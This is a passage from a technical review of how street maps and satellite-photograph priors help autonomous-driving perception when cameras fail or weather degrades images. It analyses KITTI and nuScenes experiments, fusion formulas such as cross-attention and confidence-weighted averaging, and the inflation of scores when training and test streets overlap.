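Zheng and colleagues tried two repairs, one of which used the photograph itself. An algorithm divided each image into 800 superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels, with about 580 pixels in each. If the mask covered more than half of a patch, the whole patch became road; otherwise, none of it did. The largest connected area of road patches became the new mask. This method removes the spill when the mask covers 40% of a patch of grass, but it also removes real road when the mask covers only 40% of a patch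 of asphalt at the road's edge, and the team found that it tended to clip the edges. It also depends on the patch borders following the kerb. Under snow or across a hard shadow, they may follow something else, so this repair is weakest in the conditions where a map should be most useful.

The other repair left the photograph out and allowed for errors in the car's position. The team drew the mask from 100 slightly different viewpoints, chosen at random within 1 metre and 10 degrees of the recorded position and heading, and averaged the results:

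$$P(x_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}B_j(x_i)$$

Each pixel's value is the fraction of the 100 road masks that mark it as road, so a pixel that 73 of the masks mark as road gets 0.73. The method came from *Combining Priors, Appearance, and Context for Road Detection* (Álvarez, López and colleagues, 2014).

Averaging rightly makes the mask less certain with distance, but ten degrees is a large variation in heading. At a distance of 40 metres, turning the viewpoint by ten degrees moves a pixel in the middle of a straight, 7-metre-wide road 7 metres sideways on the map, and five degrees is enough to take it off the road. If the headings are spread evenly over the range, only about half the masks mark that pixel as road, so its average is 0.5. A pixel in the middle of the road at 10 metres gets 1. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues report in *Vision meets Robotics* that KITTI's positioning unit had a nominal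 resolution of 2 centimetres and 0.1 degrees, so the averaging probably blurred the distant road much more than GPS errors required. Some of that blur may have helped to compensate for errors in the map.

### Three sensor masks and a fixed weight

The team made two more masks from the camera image. One used GrabCut, a colour method. It started from two fixed rectangles, one across the top of the image that was assumed to be background and one near the bottom that was assumed to be road. It modelled the colours in each, then classified the remaining pixels as road or background. The team acknowledges that shadow and poor light limit this method. The other camera method detected edges, fitted lines to the lane markings and filled the space between them, which requires clear and nearly straight markings. For a fifth mask, the team used software to keep the lidar points that lay on the ground,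 project them into the image and fill the gaps.

The team averaged the five masks and counted a pixel as road if its average exceeded a cut-off, which they chose from a precision-recall curve. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Mask | Marked two-way road | Marked multi-lane road | Unmarked road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, drawn directly | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Map, superpixel repair | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
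| Map, average of 100 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Camera, colour | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Camera, lane markings | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Lidar | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| All five combined | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Lidar had the highest recall of all the masks (0.99, 0.97 and 0.91) and the lowest precision (0.33, 0.60 and 0.47). The method judged only height, so it missed very little road but also marked pavements, cycle lanes and grass verges, which are almost level with the road. The low precision was due more to the processing than to the sensor. LoDNN, a 2017 neural network for lidar data, scores 0.93 and 0.96 on KITTI's leaderboard for the two types of marked road.

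The low scores on marked two-way roads have another cause. Zheng and colleagues scored these images against an outline of only the car's own lane, while the map masks covered the whole road. KITTI also provides an outline of the whole road for the same images. If the car's lane makes up 60% of the visible road, a perfect outline of the whole road has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.6, which gives an F1 of only 0.75. The first column is therefore a poor measure of how well any of the masks matched the road.

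The combined mask beat the colour mask by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the experiment can't show that the map produced this gain. The team didn't report a combination of the two camera masks and lidar without the map, which might have done as well. They also tuned the combined mask's cut-off on its own curve, but didn't do the same for the colour mask. The combined mask's advantage came from higher precision, which rose from 0.76 to 0.82 on unmarked roads, while recall fell from 0.86 to 0.82.

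A more basic problem is that fixed weights give the camera methods the same influence in good light and bad. Suppose the cut-off for road is a score of one half. A patch of road in deep shadow that both camera methods reject still scores 0.6, because the two map masks and lidar mark it as road, so it correctly remains road. But the same score can be wrong in clear light, when both camera methods correctly reject a strip of new pavement where an old map still shows road. The map masks mark the strip as road, and so does lidar because the strip is flat, so it also scores 0.6 and is wrongly classified as road.

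The sum treats these two cases alike because its weights are the same in good light and bad. Bayes' rule could distinguish them, given the camera's reliability at that moment. The map also has more influence than a weight of 0.2 suggests. Both map masks come from the same map and GPS position, so they tend to be wrong together, and they make up 40% of the total weight. Zheng and colleagues noted that the weights could be set by confidence or optimised, but they left this for later because they only wanted to demonstrate that the map could be used.

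### Why the neural network gained nothing from the map

Zheng and colleagues also trained a neural network to mark the road, using five different inputs. When they added the map to the photograph, they supplied the averaged map mask as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue.

| Input to the network | Marked two-way road | Marked multi-lane road | Unmarked road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.849 | 0.886 | 0.877 |
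| Map | 0.842 | 0.867 | 0.880 |
| Image and map | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.868 |
| Combined mask | 0.825 | 0.871 | 0.890 |
| Image and combined mask | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.892 |

Adding the map to the image lowered the score by 0.001 to 0.009. The team described the differences between inputs as not significant, and with only 289 labelled images they could easily be due to chance. Adding the combined mask raised the score on two road types and lowered it on the third, but that mask also contains lidar and camera results, so the gains can't be credited to the map.

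The map masks most likely brought no gain because the photographs were good. In clear daylight, an image shows the edge of the road more precisely than a volunteer's map combined with a GPS position. Bayes' rule also implies that a map adds little to a clear image. A network that already finds most of the road makes its remaining mistakes largely at the edges, where a map mask that is off by a metre is more likely to mislead than to help. A few hundred images may also be too few for a network to learn when to ignore the map.

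The map alone did almost as well as the image, which is harder to explain. The same averaged mask scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.70 before it went through the network and 0.84, 0.87 and 0.88 afterwards, although the network received no image of the street. The improvement must have come from the training labels, which taught the network what a road usually looks like from this car's windscreen.

Knowing where the road usually appears in the image helps a lot on KITTI. In *A New Performance Measure and Evaluation Benchmark for Road Detection Algorithms*, Fritsch, Kühnl and Geiger averaged the correct masks of all the training images and used the result as the prediction for every test image. This fixed template, which used neither a map nor the current photograph, scored an F1 of 0.78 for the road. That is higher than the mask drawn directly from the map scored on any road type, although the comparison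 is rough because the test images differ. For the car's own lane, the template scored 0.89, slightly better than a trained detector at 0.88.

Fritsch and colleagues attribute the template's success to KITTI's mostly straight roads and to scoring in the driver's view, where scores depend mainly on the ground close to the car. On flat ground, the number of pixels that a square metre of road fills shrinks with the cube of its distance, so a square metre at 10 metres fills 64 times as many pixels as one at 40 metres. The ground directly in front of a moving car is nearly always road. When they scored the same predictions from above, where every square metre counts equally, the template's score fell to 0.70 for the road and 0.74 for the lane, while the trained detector scored 0.86 and 0.84. Zheng and colleagues scored in the driver's view, which made it easier for any method that had learned the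 usual shape of a road to score well.

Geographic overlap may also have helped. KITTI's road images come from five days of driving, and some are only 20 metres apart. Zheng and colleagues don't state how they divided the labelled images between training and testing. If neighbouring images were split between the two sets, the network could have learned how the map was misaligned on a street and corrected for it a few metres further on.

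Their explanation was that training eventually converged with every input, only at different speeds. This is weak evidence that the inputs are equally informative, because a large network can fit a few hundred training images using almost any input that varies from image to image and still fail on a new street.

One of their side experiments came closer to a camera failure. They trained a network on photographs and tested it on views drawn from the map. It scored 0.61, 0.81 and 0.72, compared with 0.85, 0.89 and 0.88 for the network trained and tested on photographs. It kept most of its accuracy on multi-lane roads, which is encouraging for a car that has lost its camera entirely. However, a camera in snow or darkness normally keeps producing pictures, and the experiment didn't test how much weight the software should give them.

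In another side experiment, the network learned from photographs labelled with map masks instead of by human annotators, and scored 0.65, 0.78 and 0.69 on new photographs. A group led by Ankit Laddha had already developed this idea further. According to the survey *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018), they derived a rough road area from a 3D scene around the car, then kept only the parts whose colours fitted the road. Their map-supervised entry on KITTI's leaderboard scored 0.87 and 0.90 on the two types of marked road, measured from above and against the whole road. Used this way, the map saves labelling work but gives the car no extra information on a dark street.

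### Shadow in the earlier work

Shadows were a central concern for José Álvarez and his colleagues, who worked on road detection in Barcelona and later in Canberra. In *3D Scene Priors for Road Detection*, Alvarez, Gevers and Lopez (2010) combined several kinds of visual evidence, including the horizon, the vanishing point and previous video frames, and found that the combination worked better than any one kind alone. The 2014 paper that introduced the averaged mask added the street map as another source of evidence.

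Álvarez and colleagues multiplied their evidence instead of adding it up:

$$P(x_i)\propto L_{\text{map}}(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{6}L_j(x_i)$$

L_map is the averaged map mask, and the other six terms are visual cues: colour, horizon, vanishing point, lane markings, the 3D layout of the scene and the general shape of the road. Each term ranges from 0 to 1. The formula is a simple form of Bayes' rule that treats the cues as independent.

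When estimates from several sources are multiplied, a zero from any one of them makes the result zero. The team therefore widened the range of viewpoints until every road pixel in their calibration images appeared in at least 10 of the 100 masks. The map could then make a stretch of road look unlikely, but it couldn't rule it out. In exchange, the team accepted a mask that covered more than the actual road.

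For the colour cue, they converted each photograph into an image almost free of shadows:

$$I=\log\frac{R}{G}\cos\theta+\log\frac{B}{G}\sin\theta$$

R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue values. A shadow that halves all three leaves both ratios unchanged. Real shadows also change the colour of the light, because the sky that lights them is bluer than the sun. The angle θ cancels this shift. This angle depends on the camera and was 37.5 degrees for their camera.

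The conversion worked well in ordinary shadows, but in half-shadow and bright highlights the colour and 3D layout cues sometimes detected no road or marked every pixel as road. Strong shadows also disrupted detection of the vanishing point. The map mask stayed the same in all of these cases because the software made it without using the photograph. This is an advantage, but it follows from the design and needed no experiment. The mask was still vulnerable to errors in the map and to city streets where buildings blocked the GPS signal.

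Because the method multiplied the map's value by those of the cues, one failed cue could stop the map from correcting a shadowed patch. If the map and five of the cues each give the patch 0.9, but the colour cue fails and gives it 0.05, the product is 0.03. It would have been 0.48 if the colour cue had also given 0.9. In the five-mask sum that Zheng and colleagues used, a failed mask lowers a pixel's score by at most 0.2. A system with fixed settings therefore has to choose between adding, which protects against a sensor that fails badly, and multiplying, which lets a good sensor overrule a wrong map.

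The 2014 team recorded from daybreak to afternoon, on sunny, cloudy and rainy days, and labelled 2,000 images by hand. Combining all the visual cues with the map and the road found in previous frames gave the best area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a method separates road from background across all possible cut-offs. However, using previous frames made the system slightly worse at leaving vehicles and pedestrians out of the road area. The team broke the results down by type of road (city, motorway and secondary road) but not by weather or light, so the results don't show whether the map helped more in rain or in low sun.

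A related project used a recording of an earlier drive as its map. In *Road Detection via On-line Label Transfer*, Alvarez, Diego and colleagues (2014) stored a video of a route in light traffic together with its road masks. On a later drive, software matched each new frame to a stored one, turned the stored mask to fit the new camera angle and used it as a first estimate of the road. Matching shadow-free versions of the images cut the average matching error from 1.75 frames to 1.05. This is one of the few measured results on lighting from this period, but it applies to frame matching rather than road detection.

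The software then compared the two frames and removed from the road mask any area that looked different, assuming that a car or person was there. A large difference in lighting could make this step fail. If the comparison uses ordinary brightness, a new shadow across the road also looks like an object. Fresh snow would be worse because it changes nearly every pixel.

### Daylight in Karlsruhe

Zheng and colleagues write that shadow and snow limit cameras and lidar, and that map data can help. They didn't test either condition separately, and KITTI offered little opportunity to do so. Geiger and colleagues recorded it in the daytime on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011, and listed night, tunnels, fog and rain as subjects for future recordings. *4Seasons* (2020), which presents a dataset recorded in several seasons, notes that KITTI covers each scene only once and in similar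 weather. Some of the road images do contain strong sunlight and shadows, as Fritsch and colleagues point out, but the benchmark groups its images by road markings, so its scores don't show whether a method fails more often in shadow.

These experiments show that a free street map and a GPS position are enough to draw a rough outline of the road, and that averaging over possible positions improves it. They can't show how much the outline helps when the sensors fail, because that requires comparing scores with and without the map on the same streets, in both clear and bad conditions. For clear conditions, Zheng and colleagues' network scored 0.879 with the map and 0.886 without it on multi-lane roads in daylight. To get scores for bad conditions, researchers had to degrade the sensor data artificially or record in bad weather.

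## Experiments that simulate camera failure and bad weather

To measure how much a map helps when cameras fail, researchers need to test the same street in good and bad conditions, with and without the map. Software can simulate the bad conditions from one clean recording by corrupting the camera images or replacing them with black ones, while leaving the map prior and the ground-truth labels unchanged. The street, the traffic and the car's position are identical in both versions, so any drop in the perception score comes from the altered images.

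Most of these experiments start from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. The car had a lidar and six cameras with a combined 360-degree view. The task is online map construction, scored by mean average precision (mAP).

### How the software makes darkness, fog and snow

In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024) assembled MapBench, a set of corruptions that later studies of map priors have adopted. It has eight types of corruption for camera images and eight for lidar, each at an easy, moderate and hard setting. The camera effects come from *RoboBEV*, a benchmark that Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) built mainly for object detectors. Of these, the fog and snow date back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a study of image classifiers.

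Low light is the simplest effect to simulate. The software darkens the picture with a scale factor of 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3. A darkened daytime photograph still has daytime lighting, so it lacks the headlights and bright pools under streetlamps that a camera would see at night.

To simulate fog, the software lays a cloudy texture over the image. The diamond-square algorithm generates the texture on a grid by averaging neighbouring points and adding a random offset. It then repeats this step on finer grids with smaller offsets. The settings control the cloud's thickness and smoothness. The texture does not depend on distance, whereas real fog hides a crossing 40 metres away much more than the road paint beside the car.

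To simulate snow, the software fills a layer with random values, enlarges it, deletes everything below a threshold, smears the remaining flecks so they appear to fall, and blends the layer with the photograph. At the easy setting, the values have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, so about 9% of the values exceed it. The figure is 16% at the moderate setting and 12% at the hard one, where the flecks are fewer but larger and brighter.

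MapBench also simulates broken cameras. In a "camera crash", two, four or five of the six cameras stay dark. In "frame lost", each camera drops out in each frame with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6.

Researchers choose how strong to make each simulated effect. Xie and colleagues picked settings meant to avoid very large performance drops, which could make their conclusions unreliable. Their reference detector, DETR3D, kept about 22% of its mAP in the simulated snow. Map construction was far more sensitive than detection.

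Hao and colleagues measure this with a resilience rate, the average score at the three settings divided by the score on clean images:

$$RR=\frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{easy}}+\text{mAP}_{\text{moderate}}+\text{mAP}_{\text{hard}}}{3\times\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

MapTRv2, a camera-only system that many later studies use for comparison, had an mAP of 61.5 on clean images. It kept 82.5% of that score in fog, 52.6% in low light, 30.6% with crashed cameras and 1.7% in snow, where its mAP was about 1. The best version of BeMapNet, another camera-only system, kept 26% of its score in snow.

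Systems that used only lidar also did poorly in snow, keeping between 23% and 50% of their scores when MapBench added it to the laser data. In *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, Hao, Liu and colleagues corrupted camera and lidar data at the same time. Two systems that combined the sensors kept 68% and 76% of their scores in fog, but only 20% and 24% in snow. The team then improved both systems, partly by hiding one sensor's features at random during training. The improved versions kept 93% of their scores when the cameras crashed and the lidar was intact, but still only 24% and 30% in snow, when the sensors supplied misleading data rather than none.

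### Four ways to merge a satellite photograph with camera data

Adding a second source of data doesn't guarantee a backup when the first fails. Hao and colleagues tested a version of MapTR, the predecessor of MapTRv2, that used both cameras and lidar. When they blacked out the cameras, its score fell from 62.5 to 22.5, below the 33.4 scored by a version trained only on lidar. The combined network depended so heavily on the cameras that it made poor use of the lidar without them. A network can make poor use of a map prior for the same reason, so the method of combining the inputs matters.

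In systems that use a satellite prior, one network turns the camera images into features on a BEV grid, and another does the same with the satellite photograph. Each grid cell x then has two feature vectors, F_cam(x) and F_sat(x).

**Cross-attention** searches the photograph for features that match the camera's. The network computes a query q from each camera cell, and a key k and a value v from each satellite cell. It compares the query with every key and adds up the values, with more weight on the better matches:

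$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d}},\qquad F_{\text{fuse}}(i)=F_{\text{cam}}(i)+\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$$

Here i is a camera cell, j and l are satellite cells, and d is the length of the query.

Suppose the camera shows part of a pedestrian crossing and the satellite grid has 100 cells. If the query gets a matching score of 6 with the right cell and 0 with the other 99, the right cell receives 80% of the weight. If the camera goes dark, the query contains no trace of the crossing, so it might score 0 with every cell, and each would receive 1%. The result is then an average of the whole satellite photograph, which may indicate that there is a crossing but not where it is. A noisy image can be worse, because its query may match a roof or a car park. The formula also adds the camera's own features back in, even if the image is dark or noisy.

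*SATMapTR* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to the failed matching, while *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the path that adds the corrupted camera features back. Both faults follow from the formula, and they can occur together. Kim and colleagues tested the effect by changing only the fusion method in their own system. They scored the resulting grids by mean intersection over union. For each type of map element, this metric divides the area where prediction and truth overlap by the total area covered by either, then averages the results across types.

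| Fusion method | Clean images | Front camera dark | All six cameras dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 45.5 | 34.2 | 0.9 |
| Self-attention across both grids | 52.3 | 47.9 | 30.4 |
| Convolution | 52.6 | 48.6 | 35.9 |
| Confidence-weighted average | 53.5 | 50.9 | 40.3 |

SatforHDMap, an earlier system with cross-attention, avoided the collapse to 0.9. It restricts which cells the attention can match, and it kept about half of its mAP with all cameras dark.

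**A cell-by-cell sum** avoids the search. The software adds F_cam(x) and F_sat(x) for the same patch of ground and passes the result through a small network. Convolution is similar, but it places the two lists of features side by side and applies learned filters to each cell and its neighbours. In both methods, the satellite features reach the right cell even if the camera features are useless. But neither method has an explicit way to reduce the influence of the camera features, so in snow the network has to interpret a combination of good satellite features and bad camera features.

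SATMapTR uses the sum and puts its effort into cleaning up the photograph first. Trees, shadows and buildings produce strong features that have nothing to do with lanes. **Gated filtering** works through five levels of satellite features, from coarse context to fine detail. At each step it enlarges the coarser features, joins them to the next finer ones and splits the result into three parts, g, i and c. Part c goes through a convolution for local detail, part i passes through unchanged, and g controls how much of both survives:

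$$s=\text{GELU}(g)\odot[\,i,\ \text{Conv}(c)\,]$$

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. GELU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero, so a gate value of 2 becomes about 1.95 and a value of −2 becomes about −0.05. With training, the gate can therefore shrink the features produced by a tree's shadow to almost nothing while keeping those produced by a crossing.

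On clean images, MapTRv2 scored 61.5. Adding the unfiltered photograph raised this to 62.6, filtering without the gate to 71.5, and filtering with the gate to 73.8. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the levels, and the gate added 2.3 points. Patch-based cross-attention lowered the score to 43.5. The gate responds only to the photograph, not to whether the cameras are working.

**A confidence-weighted average** does respond to that. In ReSMap, a small side network takes the camera grid and estimates, for every cell, the probability that it contains a divider, a boundary or a crossing. The highest of these probabilities is the camera's confidence r_cam(x). A second side network does the same for the satellite grid. The fused features are then

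$$F_{\text{fuse}}(x)=\frac{r_{\text{cam}}(x)\,F_{\text{cam}}(x)+r_{\text{sat}}(x)\,F_{\text{sat}}(x)}{r_{\text{cam}}(x)+r_{\text{sat}}(x)+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The rule has no learned weights of its own. If the camera's confidence falls to zero, only the satellite features remain.

In practice, ReSMap still gives black camera images some weight, although Bayes' rule would give them none. Kim and colleagues measured the average confidence in cells where the cameras had detected something in clean images. In the single-frame version of ReSMap, the camera averaged 0.69 and the photograph 0.46, which gives the camera about 60% of the weight. With all six cameras dark, the camera's confidence was still 0.28, so the black images got roughly 38% of the weight. The network presumably relies on where lines usually are, as the KITTI template did.

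The camera's confidence can also be high when its reading is wrong. A shadow that looks like a lane line raises that confidence and so gives the camera more weight, even though the photograph may correctly show bare asphalt there.

ReSMap applies a second gate when it draws the map. Its decoder has 100 slots, known as object queries, each of which can produce one line or crossing. The software makes three copies of every slot, which draw on the camera grid, the satellite grid and the fused grid respectively. It then merges the updated copies Q_m with weights that depend on a learned score WQ_m (apart from a normalisation step):

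$$\alpha_m=\frac{e^{WQ_m}}{\sum_n e^{WQ_n}},\qquad Q'=\sum_m \alpha_m Q_m$$

If all three copies score 1, each gets a third of the weight. If the camera copy's score drops to −1 and the others stay at 1, its weight falls to 6%. When Kim and colleagues blacked out every camera, the camera copy's weight fell in 98% of the slots.

An earlier version gave each source its own slots. Training assigned each road boundary to whichever slot already predicted it best, so the camera slots learned to predict boundaries and the satellite slots hardly did. When three front cameras were dark, the boundary score fell from 51.0 to 22.1, and the satellite slots couldn't make up the loss. Sharing the slots forces every source to contribute to every type of element.

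### SATMapTR in simulated weather

In December 2025, Huang and colleagues published SATMapTR, which they built on MapTRv2. They used MapBench's software to compare the two, which comes close to testing one system with and without a satellite prior. The mAP scores below cover an area of 120 by 60 metres around the car.

| Simulated condition | MapTRv2 (cameras) | SATMapTR (cameras and satellite) | Gain |
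|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 32.2 | 48.7 | 16.5 |
| Camera crash | 29.3 | 47.4 | 18.1 |
| Fog | 29.4 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| Frame lost | 23.5 | 44.1 | 20.6 |
| Low light | 13.8 | 44.2 | 30.4 |
| Snow | 1.4 | 33.9 | 32.5 |

SATMapTR's gain over MapTRv2 is roughly twice as large in low light or snow as in normal conditions. This fits Bayes' rule, under which a prior matters most when the camera data is weakest. In low light and snow, SATMapTR scored higher than MapTRv2 did on clean images.

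The large area gives the satellite image an advantage, since the image is as sharp 60 metres ahead as beside the car. MapTRv2 had scored 61.5 in the usual area of 60 by 30 metres, so distance alone cut its score almost in half, even without simulated bad weather.

The camera-crash test is also easier than it looks. MapTRv2 kept 91% of its score in this test, compared with 31% in MapBench. The larger area is unlikely to explain such a gap, so Huang and colleagues probably dropped fewer cameras. Their result provides little evidence about a car that has lost most of its view.

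Snow lowered SATMapTR's score by 14.8 points, far more than any other condition. The cameras contributed almost nothing useful in snow, as MapTRv2's score of 1.4 shows, but SATMapTR still added their features cell by cell to those from the photograph, which probably caused part of the drop. The streets on which Huang and colleagues tested are an even bigger source of uncertainty.

### Streets that the network has seen before

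These experiments used the official division of nuScenes into training and test data, which keeps each drive in one set but allows the same streets to appear in both. The dataset covers only about 5 square kilometres, and the car drove through many streets repeatedly. Lilja and colleagues found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) that 79% of the validation frames and 85% of the test frames lie within 5 metres of a training frame.

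When the training and test data cover the same streets, a network can recognise a place and reproduce the lane lines it learned there. In one example, MapTR drew the edge of a side road that wasn't visible in any camera image, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks and barriers. After training only on other streets, MapTR missed both.

Lilja and colleagues then split the data so that training and test streets no longer overlapped, and MapTRv2's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 mAP. When they trained it on some of the dataset's cities and districts and tested it on others, it averaged 21.4 mAP. Training on four times as many frames from the same drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the official split but by no more than 0.7 when the training and test streets were separate, because more views of the same places help a network memorize them but do little to help it map new ones.

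On Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities, about 45% of validation frames lie within 5 metres of a training frame. Using separate streets for training and validation lowered MapTRv2's score from 65.3 to 55.2. Overlap thus inflates scores much less when the training data covers a larger area.

Overlap between training and test streets distorts weather tests in two ways. First, a camera-only system that has memorised the test streets already has a hidden map prior, and snow on the image may stop it from recognising the place. Part of its drop in performance then comes from failing to recognise the street rather than from losing sight of the markings. Second, a satellite prior makes memorising even easier. Two camera images of a street differ in traffic and light, but two crops of a stored satellite photograph can contain identical pixels, shifted by a few metres. The network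 may therefore have seen the same picture in training, together with the correct lane lines.

Kim and colleagues trained and tested ReSMap on both kinds of division. With every camera dark, the single-frame version scored 78.7 on overlapping streets and 40.1 on separated ones. Part of the gap may come from differences between the test streets, but most of it is probably due to the model memorising streets it saw in training. SATMapTR's scores and the original MapBench results all come from overlapping streets. They are useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but they probably overstate how well those methods would work in a new neighbourhood.

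### ReSMap with all six cameras dark

ReSMap's main results come from a split that puts training and test data on separate streets. This split differs from Lilja and colleagues' but has the same purpose. Kim and colleagues replaced one, three or all six camera images with black ones and measured mAP over an area of 60 by 30 metres.

| System | Inputs | Clean | Front camera dark | Three front cameras dark | All dark |
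|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTracker | Cameras | 40.3 | 23.0 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| DAMap | Cameras, lidar | 39.4 | 35.8 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| SDTagNet | Cameras, SD map | 25.8 | 19.8 | 14.5 | 4.0 |
| SatforHDMap | Cameras, satellite | 27.0 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 14.3 |
| ReSMap, single frames | Cameras, satellite | 47.3 | 44.2 | 42.6 | 40.1 |
| ReSMap with memory | Cameras, satellite | 54.9 | 50.3 | 45.1 | 32.9 |

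With no cameras, the single-frame ReSMap did as well as MapTracker did with all its cameras. DAMap kept about three quarters of its score because of its lidar, which the test did not degrade.

SDTagNet, which uses OpenStreetMap, lost almost all of its score, falling to 4.0. A predicted lane divider counts as correct only if it lies within 1.5 metres of the real one, and an SD map is rarely that precise. A system gets no credit for getting the general course of the road right, so the SD map may still have helped the car despite the low score.

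The comparison between systems doesn't isolate the effect of the maps, either. SDTagNet and SatforHDMap scored below the camera-only MapTracker even on clean images, because the networks differ in much more than their priors. MapTracker, for instance, also uses information from previous frames. Kim and colleagues didn't report results for ReSMap without the photograph.

ReSMap's advantage also depends on the type of map element. On clean images, ReSMap with memory scored 23.6 points higher than MapTracker on pedestrian crossings and 13.6 on road boundaries, but only 6.6 on lane dividers. The broad white stripes of a crossing are easy to find from above, while a thin dashed line may be only a pixel wide in photographs with a resolution of up to 15 centimetres. The results for dark cameras are averaged over all three types, so they don't show how well the system could place the dividers, which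 a car needs to stay in its lane.

As more cameras failed, ReSMap's memory went from improving its performance to worsening it. The version with memory combines stored camera features from earlier frames with the current ones, so during a total failure the memory fills with features from black images. Its average camera confidence fell from 0.75 to 0.17, compared with a fall from 0.69 to 0.28 in the single-frame version. The version with memory had also relied more on the cameras to begin with, so losing them affected it more. The cameras were dark throughout this test. If they failed in the middle of a drive, features stored before the failure could still help for the first few frames.

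The results broadly held up on separated streets in Argoverse 2, where Kim and colleagues used Google Maps photographs taken several years before or after the drives. With all cameras dark, the single-frame ReSMap's score fell from 67.4 to 46.9, SDTagNet's from 67.8 to 18.6, and MapTracker's from 71.3 to 0.2. On clean images, MapTracker beat the single-frame ReSMap and trailed ReSMap with memory by only 4.5 points, compared with 14.6 on nuScenes. The cameras did much better on this dataset, so the photographs added less.

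### Partial damage, and the role of training

Black images are an extreme case and easy to recognise. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also report tests with MapBench's eight camera corruptions at all three settings. On separated streets, the systems kept the following average shares of their clean scores.

| System | Average resilience rate | Corruption error (MapTracker = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReSMap with memory | 90.8% | 0.712 |
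| SatforHDMap | 90.4% | 1.052 |
| MapTRv2 with lidar | 87.3% | 0.927 |
| DAMap | 85.5% | 0.920 |
| SDTagNet | 66.9% | 1.132 |
| MapTracker | 65.7% | 1.000 |

The resilience rate makes SatforHDMap look almost as good as ReSMap, although its clean score is only half as high, because a system that gains little from its cameras loses little when they fail. The corruption error corrects for this by comparing how far each system falls short of a perfect score with how far the camera-only MapTracker does. By that measure, ReSMap did much better than MapTracker, and SatforHDMap did slightly worse.

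Kim and colleagues report only these averages, not separate results for snow, fog and low light. The strong results for a satellite prior in simulated snow therefore still come only from SATMapTR, with its overlapping streets. The two lidar systems again benefited from undamaged laser data. When Hao, Liu and colleagues added snow to the data from both sensors, the scores of systems of this kind fell by more than three quarters.

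ReSMap may also have succeeded because of how it was trained. In 30% of training steps, the software erased or disturbed part of the features, usually those from the cameras, to simulate failures. None of the competing systems were trained this way. Kim and colleagues therefore trained an earlier version of ReSMap with and without this feature dropout, and added the dropout to three competitors.

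| System | Clean, without dropout | Clean, with dropout | All dark, without dropout | All dark, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSMap with memory (earlier version) | 51.6 | 53.0 | 35.5 | 36.0 |
| DAMap | 39.4 | 38.3 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| SatforHDMap | 27.0 | 27.6 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| SDTagNet | 25.8 | 26.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Dropout made little difference to any of them, and Kim and colleagues conclude that ReSMap's resilience comes from its architecture. The evidence mostly supports this, but the test doesn't fully separate the effects of architecture and training. ReSMap's training also excluded the camera copies from the decoder's gate in about 30% of scenes, which is another way to train it to work without cameras. Kim and colleagues describe removing only the feature dropout for the test.

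In the same table, the final version of ReSMap with memory scored 54.9 on clean images, 1.9 points higher than the earlier version with dropout. With all cameras dark, it scored 32.9, 3.1 points lower than the earlier version. A team that selects settings only by the clean score can make performance under camera failure worse without noticing.

### What the simulations leave out

Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse in snow to snow covering the road and making its markings unrecognisable. But their software simulates snow by scattering flecks over the whole picture, including the houses and the sky, and the markings are still visible between the flecks. On a real street after a snowfall, the air can be clear, so that the camera sharply shows house fronts, posts and snowbanks, and only the markings are missing. A network might cope with one of these situations and fail in the other.

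The systems had also not been trained on images with such flecks. Some of MapTRv2's collapse may therefore come from unfamiliar images rather than lost information. In the *SnowyLane* simulations, training on snowy frames restored most of the accuracy that two camera-based detectors had lost in the image. Hao and colleagues found that merely varying the colours and brightness of training images raised MapTR's average resilience rate from 41% to 49%. A fairer comparison for SATMapTR would be a camera-only system trained on simulated snow and darkness. It would probably score well above 1.4 in snow, and the photograph's advantage would shrink.

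MapBench also damages each frame separately, a limitation that Hao and colleagues acknowledge. Its fog texture differs in every image, so a system that combines several frames may partly average it away. But a real fog bank or a covered road looks much the same from one frame to the next.

In these tests, the cameras fail but the prior stays intact. The software crops the photograph at the car's recorded position, although both SATMapTR and ReSMap lose accuracy when that position is wrong. The tests score predictions against an HD map of permanent structures, which the photograph also shows. A system that ignored its cameras and traced every line from the photograph would have a resilience rate of 100%. So the experiments can detect when a system relies too little on the prior, but can hardly detect when it relies too much.

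ReSMap's score of 40.1 with all cameras dark measures how well a network can trace lane lines on a stored picture of an unfamiliar street. This ability can help a car keep its lane for a few seconds while it brakes, but it can't help the car detect what is on the road.

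## Tests on recordings made in real rain, darkness and snow

Real rain puts droplets on the camera lens, spray in the air and reflections on the road, a mixture that MapBench's corruptions don't reproduce. Recordings made in real weather contain all of it. Unlike in a controlled simulation, however, the car drove some streets in rain and others in sunshine, so a lower score in rain may come from the weather or from harder streets. The main tests of map priors in real weather use nuScenes, whose validation set has 150 drives of 20 seconds each. Only a minority of these took place in rain or at night.

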